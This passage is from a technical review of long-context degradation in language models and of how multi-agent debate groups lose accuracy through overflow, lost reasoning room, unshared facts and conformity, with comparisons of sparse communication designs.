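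These results undermine two of the main arguments that length causes the loss, but they do not refute that explanation for reasoning tasks. When Liu repeated the masking test on MMLU with two other models, the models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, similar to the losses in the original study. No test used visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens, so it's unclear whether the positional gap caused all of that loss.

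Distance could also plausibly hurt reasoning through the way a model encodes position. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that attention with rotary position embeddings becomes inconsistent as the context grows, in that a token that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different position. The proof depends only on the length of the text, not on its content.

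Wu, Du and Peng (2026) examined this in 49 task settings in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*. Reasoning tasks suffered mainly from such reversals, and retrieval tasks mainly from difficulty telling neighbouring positions apart. Adjusting the fastest-rotating parts of the queries and keys, without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 25 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The theory covers only a single attention head. But if reasoning and retrieval fail in different ways, Liu's retrieval results may not carry over to reasoning.

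### Tests on larger models

Experiments with larger models confirm that competing content lowers accuracy even when the question has a clear answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) mixed one passage containing the answer with unrelated passages and "hard" ones on the same topic, after removing any hard passage that also contained the answer. At a fixed length of 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell as the share of hard passages rose, including on Qwen3-Next-80B. Raising the share from zero to 10% usually caused much more than a tenth of the total loss. On one dataset, it caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's loss.

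They explain this with attention scores measured on Llama-3.1-8B. Tokens in a repeated filler sentence scored about 7 to 10 points below the needed passage, while tokens in hard passages scored only 2 to 3 below. Hard tokens scored 5.83 points higher than filler tokens on average, so one hard token received as much attention as about 340 filler tokens. If hard passages make up 10% of the padding, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to padding.

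But a filtering experiment in the same paper supports the length explanation. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens, about 26,000 of them from hard passages and the rest from random Wikipedia passages. They shortened the input to 47,000 tokens by removing only random passages. Accuracy rose nearly as much as in the reverse test, which started with mostly hard passages and removed only those. Removing hard passages was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none were left.

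Removing the random passages helped, but it should have changed almost nothing if hard tokens took 340 times as much attention as random ones. Random Wikipedia passages may compete more strongly than the repeated sentence used to measure that ratio. If they don't, the gain must come from the shorter input. The experiment used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

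Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested reasoning by placing a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. When the filler was worked solutions to other problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. With neutral prose as filler, it was 2 percentage points more accurate in the middle than at the end.

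Two more of the five models tested with neutral prose stayed within 4 points at every length. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at 64,000 tokens, which could be chance, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 30. So neutral text can hurt reasoning in some models, but comparing the middle with the end would miss any harm that affects both positions equally.

Four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, did much better when the filler was worked solutions, but they still lost 16 to 56 points in the middle when it was unanswered questions. Some of this loss may come from difficulty identifying which question to answer. In the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end.

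Irrelevant text seems to matter less for stronger models. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) used BABILong, a benchmark that hides short facts about people and objects in text from books. The test removed up to three quarters of the input but kept all the relevant facts.

| Model | Full input | A quarter of the input, all facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.279 |
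| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

The gains are statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus or GPT-5.5. Opus had room to improve, since it still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The longest inputs had only 32,000 tokens, and a quarter of the samples contained no book text before shortening, so the averages may hide a loss at longer lengths. On GraphWalks, where the inputs were much longer, removing irrelevant links made no significant difference for any of the four models.

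Arjmandi also shows how easy it is to confuse the effect of shortening an input with the effect of losing evidence. Cutting text from the middle of the BABILong inputs, regardless of relevance, lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.613. This could be misread as evidence that longer inputs help, when the score fell because the cuts had removed the answer.

Competing statements also seem to harm stronger models less when the statements do not contradict the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues asked models to find one record among 300, at a fixed length of about 20,000 tokens. When all the records had the same format but described different people or things, accuracy fell from 100% to 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and to 96.7% for GPT-4.1. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Records with similar names did not measurably reduce Claude's accuracy and reduced GPT-4.1's by less than 2 points, so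 similarity in wording is a poor measure of how strongly texts compete.

Reducing competition may restore only part of the lost accuracy. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), the small model Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly when it saw only the right passage and 24.5% when it also saw 19 strong competitors. Replacing 15 of these with weaker passages of the same length raised its score to 30.5%. The remaining loss could still come from competition rather than length, because four strong competitors were left and a few may be enough to cause most of the harm.

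### An experiment that could decide between them

The missing test would vary input length and the number of competing statements independently, on both retrieval and reasoning tasks. It could use inputs of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 tokens, each with 0, 10 or 100 competing statements of about 20 tokens. Ordinary neutral prose, visible to the model, would fill the rest. The evidence, the competing statements and the question would keep the same relative positions. Ghaffari and colleagues also call for experiments that cross length with the type of distractor.

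Contradictions would need a clear resolution, so that a wrong answer would be a real error rather than an unlucky guess. For instance, the prompt could label every statement with its source and instruct the model to trust only the inspector's report.

| Change | If length is the cause | If competing content is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| More neutral prose, no competitors | Accuracy falls | Little change |
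| More neutral prose, always 10 competitors | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| More competitors, same length | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Both causes could also act together. If ten competitors did little harm in 5,000 tokens but a lot in 500,000, a designer would need to know both the length and the number of competitors to judge how much an agent can safely read.

Researchers would also have to change attention directly to establish whether it is the mechanism. The few attempts so far have had conflicting results. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), one model's attention was spread over the equivalent of about 85 equally weighted tokens at a context length of 8,000 tokens, and about 1,180 at 64,000. Multiplying the queries by a factor that grows with length sharpened the attention and recovered a substantial part of the loss in retrieval.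 But when Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in Llama-3.1-8B by a fixed amount, accuracy fell for every share of hard passages. They suggest that this happened because the model was trained without such sharpening. A better test would increase attention only to the evidence, in the heads that retrieve it, and check whether the correct answers return at each length.

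## What happens when the long input is other agents' messages

In the long-context tests described so far, models read essays, encyclopedia passages, chat histories or lists of links, but an agent in a debate reads other agents' answers to its own question. Reading a lot could make a group do worse in at least four ways, and only one of them, agents failing to use information they have read, is long-context degradation.

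| Failure | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | The messages fill the window, so the agent cannot read them all or cannot write an answer | A larger window or shorter messages |
| Too little room to reason | The messages fit, but they use up tokens that the agent needs for its own reasoning | A larger token budget or fewer messages |
| Unused information | The agent has the needed facts in its context and enough room to reason, but misses or misreads them | A shorter input, or a model that handles long inputs better |
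| Adopted error | The agent reads a wrong answer and accepts it | Agents that judge arguments better, or a vote before any exchange |

All four lower the group's accuracy, so the final score alone doesn't show which one occurred. The cause matters because a larger context window fixes overflow but doesn't help an agent that believes a wrong answer.

### Empty answers from full windows

Overflow is easy to detect, but researchers who don't check for it can mistake it for a bad debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran more than 5,500 debates and controls with 23 open models. Some of these models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning per turn but initially had context windows of only 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. In later rounds, the transcript nearly filled the window, and the models had no room to write. They returned empty answers, which the scoring program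 counted as wrong.

This happened with five models. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, 93% to 100% of their final-round answers on three of the tasks were empty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model scored 0.24 with a 16,000-token context window and 0.82 with a 131,000-token one.

The empty answers also distorted the comparison between debate and voting without exchange. With the same number of generated answers, debate at first seemed 1.84 percentage points worse. The gap shrank to 0.30 points when Ferreira and colleagues left out the affected runs, and to 0.06 when they repeated those runs with the larger window. Nearly all of debate's apparent deficit came from a server setting. But on the hardest questions, debate seemed to have a small lead, which disappeared after the researchers corrected an output cap that had held back the voting runs.

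They recommend a window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens per turn. For seven agents, three rounds and 10,000 tokens per turn, that is 210,000 tokens. The rule is slightly too strict, because an agent in the last round reads only the 14 messages from earlier rounds and writes one of its own. This takes 150,000 tokens, still more than the larger window in the study. If a program removed the reasoning and passed on only visible answers of 500 tokens, the same agent would need about 17,000 tokens plus the question.

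### How reading takes room from reasoning

An agent can also run short of tokens before the window is completely full. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, developed a theory of this trade-off. It assumes that reading and writing share one window of *W* tokens and that agents see only the last round. With a question of *q* tokens, *n* agents, messages of *m* tokens and a small fixed overhead *c*, each agent has this much room to reason:

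*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

Each additional agent therefore costs every other agent *m* tokens of reasoning. To find out how much that matters, Nguyen and colleagues limited a single agent's output to between 64 and 4,096 tokens and measured its accuracy. The result is an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is close to zero when the limit is well below the length of a typical solution, rises steeply around that length, and then levels off. They describe it with this formula:

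accuracy = *p* × *g*^κ / (*g*^κ + *g*₀^κ)

Here *p* is the accuracy with unlimited room, *g*₀ is the room at which the agent reaches half that accuracy, and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, *g*₀ is 256 tokens, close to the median solution length of 264.

More agents also bring more votes, but agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, *n* votes are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

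*n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1))

With ρ at 0.4, ten agents count as about 2.2 independent votes, and no group can ever count as more than 2.5.

Voting helps only if the correct answer is more likely than the most common wrong one. In the theory, the edge is the difference between these two probabilities. If the most common wrong answer makes up a share *s* of all wrong answers, the edge is the accuracy minus *s* times the error rate. The best group size maximizes the edge times the square root of the effective number of votes. When the edge is negative, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

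Suppose *W* is 4,000 tokens, *q* is 200, *c* is 100 and *m* is 500. The table uses the curve fitted to Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, where *p* is 67.6%, *g*₀ is 433 and κ is 3.7. The values of ρ and *s*, both 0.4, are only illustrative.

| Agents | Room per agent | Accuracy of one agent | Effective votes | Edge | Edge × √votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 67.6% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
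| 3 | 2,700 | 67.5% | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 67.2% | 1.92 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 66.1% | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 700 | 57.8% | 2.06 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 200 | 3.7% | 2.11 | −0.35 | −0.51 |

Each added agent reduces the room left for a solution by the same amount, but accuracy hardly changes up to six agents. It then drops sharply, because 200 tokens are too few for almost any solution. Five agents do best here and six do nearly as well, but eight do far worse than one. A group that is slightly too small is therefore safer than one that is slightly too large.

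The theory needs only measurements of agents working alone, so a designer can choose a group size without running any debates. In the tests, accuracy with the sizes chosen this way averaged 1.4 points below accuracy with the best size.

### Debate and voting in the same window

Agents that vote without exchanging messages read only the question, so their room to reason doesn't shrink as the group grows. According to the theory, debate can beat voting only if reading other answers raises an agent's maximum accuracy by more than the lost room lowers it. In the example above, reading would have to raise maximum accuracy by about 0.4 points with five agents, but by 11 points with seven.

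Nguyen and colleagues compared voting with debate in 980 settings, which combined five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, four tasks, seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight agents. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings, even though the debaters answered twice. Voting was better by a statistically significant margin in 57% of the settings, and debate was in 0.5%.

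The 93% figure depends heavily on small windows. Messages took 320 tokens, so with a 1,200-token window, each agent in a group of four had fewer than 50 tokens left on school mathematics. The researchers gave agents at least 64 tokens, which is still far too few. Voting led by an average of 42 points at this window size, or 13.7 points excluding the settings that needed this minimum. At about 6,000 tokens the lead was below one point, and in further tests of one model on one task it was indistinguishable from zero in windows of up to 32,000 tokens. In large windows, then, the main argument against debate is its token use. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, almost entirely because agents read each other's messages.

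Debate did not come out ahead with large context windows either. When Nguyen and colleagues added another agent's message while keeping the space for reasoning fixed, maximum accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. The test covered only four combinations of model and task, so stronger models may gain more from reading other agents' messages.

The position of the question does not explain the collapse in small windows. Agents might lose track of a question buried under many messages, but moving it to the end, after the messages, changed accuracy by less than 1% on average. The result is weak evidence about long-context degradation in general, because inputs of a few thousand tokens are too short to cause much of it in most models.

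### When a million-token window binds

Suppose an agent needs 20,000 tokens for its reasoning and its answer, and the question and overhead again take 300. In a million-token window, the largest groups that leave this much room are:

| Message length | Agents see the last round | Agents see the full transcript, round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 1,960 agents | 653 agents |
| 20,000 tokens | 49 agents | 16 agents |

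Any ordinary debate with short messages fits in the context window. If messages are 20,000 tokens each, as long reports, code or complete reasoning traces can be, the window can limit groups of a few dozen agents, or fewer if the agents see the full transcript.

On some models, a longer input never reduces the room left to reason. GPT-6 Astra's context window fits its maximum input and maximum output together, so an agent can still write its longest possible answer after any input the server accepts. Current Claude models have one combined limit for input and output, so reading more can leave less room to reason, but only close to a million tokens.

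Degradation may begin well before the context window is full. With the effective length of 64,000 tokens assumed earlier, the limit would be 128 agents if messages are 500 tokens long, but only four if they are 20,000 tokens long. In large windows, whether agents use what they read therefore matters more than whether the messages fit.

### Facts that never reach the other agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests collective reasoning with HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks that split the necessary facts among the agents so that none of them can solve the task alone. In one task, four agents must choose between a hill, a town behind a tunnel and a city across a bridge. They all know that hotels in the city are ready and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. One agent also knows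 that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The other two each know part of the reason to avoid the tunnel. The agents must combine these facts to see that the hill is the right choice.

Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The groups did worse mainly because agents left facts out of their messages, rather than because they failed to use the messages they read. When a program made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

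Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, confirmed this with three other models. When they gave a separate decision maker the full transcript of a HiddenBench discussion, it chose correctly in 22% to 34% of cases. It was right in 34% to 37% with no notes, about what guessing would achieve, and in 62% to 90% with a list of all the facts. The transcript did worse than no notes because it mostly repeated the shared facts, which favour a wrong option. In the discussions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an automatic search found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full, although it could have missed paraphrases.

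Asking agents to share more helps, but not always enough. On three tasks, an instruction to share all information brought GPT-4.1's accuracy to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% when one agent had all the information. It worked better to require each agent to state one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to between 73% and 80% for the three models tested.

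Li and colleagues also report that larger groups and longer discussions did worse, which would fit long-context degradation. Discussion improved accuracy by 34.8 points with three agents but by only 0.6 with seven, and accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. The evidence is thin because groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and the comparison of rounds used only three tasks. Groups of six also did better than groups of five. The growing transcript is unlikely to be the main cause, since agents withheld most of the decisive facts.

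### Facts that agents receive but do not use

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three requirements for useful communication. The message format must preserve the needed information, the sender must select the right facts, and the recipient must use them correctly. If only the last requirement fails, the needed information reaches the recipient but goes unused.

Sharing only probabilities can fail even when every agent reports accurately. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each can only say that the probability of a match is 50%, and combining these estimates doesn't show whether the connectors match. In a more detailed version of this task, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the facts gave it in all 60. Debates in which agents exchange only their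 answers and confidence could lose information in the same way.

Chu and Shen tested the receiving agent by having another agent send it a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, in which it had to look up one entry. The whole table took at most 256 tokens in a compressed code, but Qwen3.5-27B still gave the wrong answer in 3 of 25 cases. It was right every time when it could ask for the entry it needed instead of receiving the whole table.

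The model made these three errors because it had too little room to reason. The whole table was in its context, but it had only 4,096 tokens for reasoning. When the researchers raised this limit to 32,768 with the same prompt, it answered all 25 cases correctly. Three errors are few, and reading a compressed code is harder than reading an ordinary message, but the result shows how easily a shortage of reasoning tokens can be mistaken for a failure to use information in the context.

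To demonstrate long-context degradation in a group of agents, an experiment would have to establish that an agent stated the needed facts and that the agent reading the messages had enough room to reason. It would then lengthen the messages without changing the facts. The experiments that split the facts among agents do part of this, but their inputs are far too short: HiddenBench tasks have only about eight facts each.

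### Other agents' answers as competing content

Messages in a debate compete with one another because they answer the same question, often in similar words, and some contradict others. If the findings on single models carry over, 100 of these messages should degrade performance more than the same amount of unrelated text, since similar statements compete more strongly for attention.

This is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. In most of the single-model experiments, the model had to find one particular fact among text included only to distract it. A debater has to decide which answer is right, and rival answers can help. It may spot the mistake in a wrong answer that shows its working, or confirm a correct answer against a second one.

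The closest test is CrossProfile, a benchmark that Imel and colleagues built from 60 scenarios such as choosing a supplier. Each scenario has 12 facts. Five support the correct option, four are irrelevant, and three are decoys, which are true but favour a competing option. For each kind of fact, a program gives every fact either to all four agents or to only one. Every agent states the facts it was given, and a separate decision maker then reads notes on the discussion.

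The hardest case is when every agent has the decoys but the supporting facts are private. With notes on all 12 facts, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 54.4% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.6%. Shorter notes that prioritized facts from the fewest agents left out the shared decoys and raised both models' accuracy to about 97%, although this removed only three sentences from an already very short text.

This shows that a few rival statements can do great harm even when the input is short, but it doesn't prove that they distracted the reader, because the decoys are real evidence. On the benchmark's scoring, the correct option leads the competing one by two points with all the facts and by five without the decoys. Removing the decoys therefore made the reader's task easier as well as shorter.

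Another comparison avoids this problem. Each line in the notes began with labels for the agents who had stated the fact. Removing the labels but keeping the facts and their order raised accuracy by 14.4 points for Qwen, 13.3 for Llama and 24.4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Randomly reassigning the labels also raised accuracy by 12.8 points for both Qwen and Llama, so the shorter text was not the main reason for the gain. The models gave extra weight to facts that many agents had stated, even though the program had given all the agents the same fact.

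The same habit can help. When everyone had the supporting facts and the decoys were private, removing the labels lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. But in a large debate the habit can do harm. If 60 of 100 agents run the same model and make the same mistake, their 60 messages contain little more evidence than one, and a reader that counts them will be too confident in the wrong answer. Because this harm comes from repetition, it would remain even if the reader used its whole context perfectly.

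### When agents adopt a wrong answer

Agents can also read a message correctly but accept it when they should not. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in different proportions, on three tasks. Debate was less accurate than a vote on the agents' initial answers in 21 of the 30 comparisons. The largest loss was on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.0% in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. The largest gain, from 57.8% to 63.4%, was also on MMLU, in the group with one agent of each kind.

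With three agents, each one reads only two other answers per round, so long inputs can hardly explain these losses. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents worked on a card puzzle that tests logical reasoning, and their discussions were even shorter, averaging fewer than 1,000 tokens. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, the group's final average score was below that agent's initial score in 46% to 51% of runs.

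Human groups did no better by this measure, at 53% to 79%, although only 96 groups were tested. In their discussions, the language models followed the majority more often than the human groups did, shared less of the information that only one member had, and settled on an answer earlier. A correct minority answer survived mainly when an agent repeated it early in the discussion.

Reading other agents' answers can do more good than harm. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents in debates made helpful changes to their answers in 7.6% of all cases and harmful changes in 4.0%. Groups of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for groups of identical models. Even so, a vote among the same number of independent answers was at least as accurate as debate on most tasks.

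Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the correct answer came up but was not selected as the final answer. In the remaining 18, either correct agents gave in to a wrong consensus or the debate showed what they call context degradation, in which messages became repetitive or lost the required format over several rounds. This is different from failing to use a long input, which had no category of its own. Such failures could have been counted under the other categories, but these debates were probably too short for them to matter much.

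### Evidence that larger groups do better

In M3MAD-Bench, accuracy rose as groups grew, which suggests that reading more messages does not always do harm. Li and colleagues ran the standard debate protocol with two to six agents on MATH, using Llama-3.1-8B, and on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Agents | MATH | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
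| 3 | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 70.2% |

The gains are small and irregular. With 500 questions per test, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the rise from two to six agents could be partly due to chance.

The improvement also doesn't seem to come from reading other answers. A vote among five independent answers scored 56.8% on MATH and 67.0% on MathVista, almost the same as a debate among five agents, so having more votes could alone account for the improvement. Averaged over seven text benchmarks, debate among three agents did slightly better than the vote of five with four of the five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and slightly worse with the fifth. Debate may therefore have a small advantage on such tasks, although it produced six answers per question instead of five.

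Accuracy in M3MAD-Bench stayed roughly level or fell slightly with more rounds of debate. Ferreira and colleagues found that accuracy in ten mixed teams rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in legal reasoning. Going from two to five agents modestly raised accuracy, while adding rounds lowered it. Each agent saw only the two most recent turns, so a growing transcript cannot explain the decline. It more likely came from agents repeating and confirming each other's mistakes.

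These results don't rule out long-context degradation in larger groups. M3MAD-Bench limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so an agent revising its answer in a group of six had at most about 25,000 tokens of messages to read, and usually far fewer. Kim and colleagues found no single best size among groups this small, where an additional vote can easily improve accuracy more than the additional reading reduces it. With hundreds of agents, another vote adds almost nothing because the agents' errors are correlated, while the amount each agent has to read keeps growing.

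## Ways to make agents read less and what each gives up

An agent's reading load depends on how many messages it receives and how long they are. A designer can remove links between agents, run fewer rounds, leave out some messages, shorten them, or have some agents merge the reports of others. The table compares most of these methods with all-to-all exchange. It covers one exchange among 100 agents, with a 500-token question and 500-token messages.

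| Method | Largest load of one agent | Whole group | Growth of the group's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 50,000 | 5 million | *n*² |
| Two peers per agent | 1,500 | 150,000 | *n* |
| Only differing answers, with three answers in the group | 1,500 | 150,000 | *n*, if the number of answers stays fixed |
| All messages in one image of 256 tokens | 756 | 75,600 | *n* |
| Orchestrator that reads every report | 50,500 | 100,500 | *n* |
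| Layers in which each merging agent reads ten reports | 5,500 | 110,500 | *n* |

Every alternative cuts the group's reading at least 33-fold. They differ in which information the agents miss, and how much that matters depends on the task.

### Fewer links

If each agent reads *k* others under last-round visibility, its load in a later round is *q* + *km*. Over *R* rounds the group reads:

*nRq* + *nkm*(*R* − 1)

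The total is linear in *n* only if *k* stays fixed. If each agent reads a fixed share of the others, such as two fifths, *k* grows with *n* and the total remains quadratic.

Information also takes longer to spread. If each agent reads *k* peers per exchange, it can draw on at most *k* + 1 agents, including itself, after one exchange and at most (*k* + 1)^*t* after *t* exchanges. Reaching all *n* agents therefore takes at least log *n* / log(*k* + 1) exchanges. With two peers each, 100 agents need at least five exchanges.

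A ring, in which every agent reads its two neighbours, is much slower. Each exchange lets an agent learn from only two more agents, so 100 agents need 50 exchanges. By then each agent has read 100 messages, one more than in a single all-to-all exchange, so a ring saves no reading if every agent has to learn from every other.

Drawing new peers at random in each round comes closer to the minimum of five, but some agents' messages go unread by chance. With 100 agents each reading two random peers, about 13% of the messages in any round have no reader.

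Under last-round visibility, a fact also travels further only if the agents that read it repeat it. If they do so 90% of the time, it survives five repetitions in 59% of cases and 50 repetitions in 0.5%. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology* proves a related condition for agreement in a simplified model, where agents converge if the links from successive rounds together connect everyone. Its method links each agent to the *k* highest-scoring peers, which does not guarantee that this condition is met.

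In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy when each of six agents read two, three, four or all five of the others. They tested the agents on mathematics and on labelling, where agents saw two responses to the same request and had to pick the one that people had judged more helpful, or less harmful. Developers can use such labels to train other models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

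| Task and model | Vote | 5 peers | 4 peers | 3 peers | 2 peers | Input saved with 2 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (one type of algebra problem), GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 33.1% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 50.0% |
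| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 53.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 53.3% |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 52.2% |

Having each agent read two peers instead of five removes 60% of the messages, but it saves less than 60% of the tokens because agents still read the question and, on MathVista, an image.

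Two peers did at least as well as five in every row, but accuracy does not otherwise change consistently with the number of peers. Three peers gave the lowest debate score in five rows and the highest in another, which looks like noise. Li and colleagues reused the same first answers for every design, which makes the comparison fair, but the GPT tests used only 100 questions each. The results are good evidence against a large loss in groups of six, but weak evidence of a gain. The labelling scores are also modest, since guessing would give 50%.

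A sparse group could do better because a link can carry errors as well as corrections. On three GSM8K problems, Li and colleagues measured how often an agent was right after reading two to five other solutions. Reading more solutions helped on easier problems, where most of them were correct, but made a correct answer much less likely on harder problems, where most were wrong. Removing links reduces both effects, so whether it helps depends on how many agents start with the right answer.

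### Whether it pays to choose the peers

If only a few messages get through, it would seem important to pick the right ones. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, score every link before each round and remove those that score below the receiving agent's average. The score of a link from one agent to another is:

credibility × reliability × difference of views / self-orientation

Credibility is an estimate of the sender's ability based on its parameter count and the amount of its training data. Reliability is the sender's average stated confidence. The difference of views measures how far the two agents' earlier answers diverged, and self-orientation is higher for agents that have taken part less.

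The test ran five different open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for up to five rounds. The table shows accuracy and average input per agent on 1,000 questions from each benchmark.

| Method | MATH | Input tokens | GPQA | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 47.4% | 1,317 | 29.1% | 2,568 |
| All-to-all | 49.2% | 6,408 | 30.6% | 12,868 |
| Fixed neighbours | 49.5% | 4,175 | 32.8% | 7,972 |
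| CortexDebate | 56.3% | 3,355 | 36.6% | 6,504 |

CortexDebate's headline saving of up to 70.79% is relative to a protocol in which agents also review each other's answers, which uses more tokens. Compared with plain all-to-all debate, it saved 47% to 62% across eight smaller tests.

The input figures are probably totals over several rounds, so they measure how much agents read overall better than they measure the size of any one context. On LongBench, where agents answer questions about long documents, all-to-all debate used five times as much input as voting. Adding a few short answers to a single prompt could not lengthen it that much.

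Most of the accuracy gain came from the choice of links. Averaged over the eight tests, all-to-all debate scored 60.5%, a sparse graph without the scoring 62.7%, and the full method 69.4%. Choosing peers by their own stated confidence gave only 62.1%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, found almost no benefit from choosing which peers each agent reads. They ran eight copies of GPT-4o-mini for 14 rounds on five benchmarks, with each agent reading two peers. Accuracy averaged 76.9% with new random peers in each round, 76.3% with a fixed ring, 76.5% with links based on how much the agents disagreed, and 76.3% with links learned on separate questions. Each method used about 57,000 tokens per question. The differences in accuracy are well within the variation between runs.

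The two findings are compatible. The agents in CortexDebate are different models, some consistently better than others, so a score can identify the better ones, whereas eight copies of one model have no lasting differences to measure. In another result that fits this explanation, Li and colleagues grouped one GPT-3.5 agent with five Mistral agents to label harmlessness, a task on which GPT-3.5 was the stronger model. The group was correct in 67.0% of cases when all five Mistral agents could read the GPT-3.5 agent's answers directly, and in 65.8% when those answers had to pass through one of the Mistral agents.

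Wang and colleagues also report no results for all-to-all debate or a plain vote, so the central comparison remains open. They show that one sparse arrangement is about as good as another for identical agents, but not that agents can read less without performing worse.

### Fewer rounds

Stopping early saved far more tokens in that study than any choice of peers. With random peers, a debate that ended at round 3 reached 77.3% accuracy with 12,400 tokens, compared with 76.9% and 57,400 tokens after 14 rounds. The shorter debate used 21.5% as many tokens, almost exactly the ratio of 3 rounds to 14. Stopping early would save even more if every agent read the full transcript.

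Wang and colleagues also tested two more elaborate stopping rules, but neither improved on this. Stopping debates once the majority was stable used 13,800 tokens and scored 76.1%. Requiring low disagreement as well used 18,600 tokens and scored 77.2%.

Early stopping can still lower accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 91.3% at round 3 and 96.0% after 14 rounds of the same debates. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least slightly higher at round 3 than at the end on all three benchmarks tested.

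Three rounds contain two exchanges. If each agent reads two peers per exchange, it can receive information from at most nine agents, including itself, by round 3. That is just enough for a group of eight, but a group of 100 would need at least five exchanges. Stopping at round 3 is therefore not safe for larger groups if agents hold different information.

### Leaving out messages that agree

Many messages in a debate repeat the same answer. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *S²-MAD*, pass on only those that differ. The method adds a filter to small discussion groups like those in *GroupDebate*:

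1. A program extracts the final answer from every message.
2. For each agent, it drops messages whose answer matches the agent's own or one the agent has already received.
3. An agent with no remaining messages skips the round and keeps its answer.
4. The debate ends when all the groups agree, or with a vote after the last round.

If a group has *a* distinct answers, each agent needs to read at most *a* − 1 messages, however large the group is. On a multiple-choice question with four options, that is at most three. If every agent gives a different answer, the filter removes nothing.

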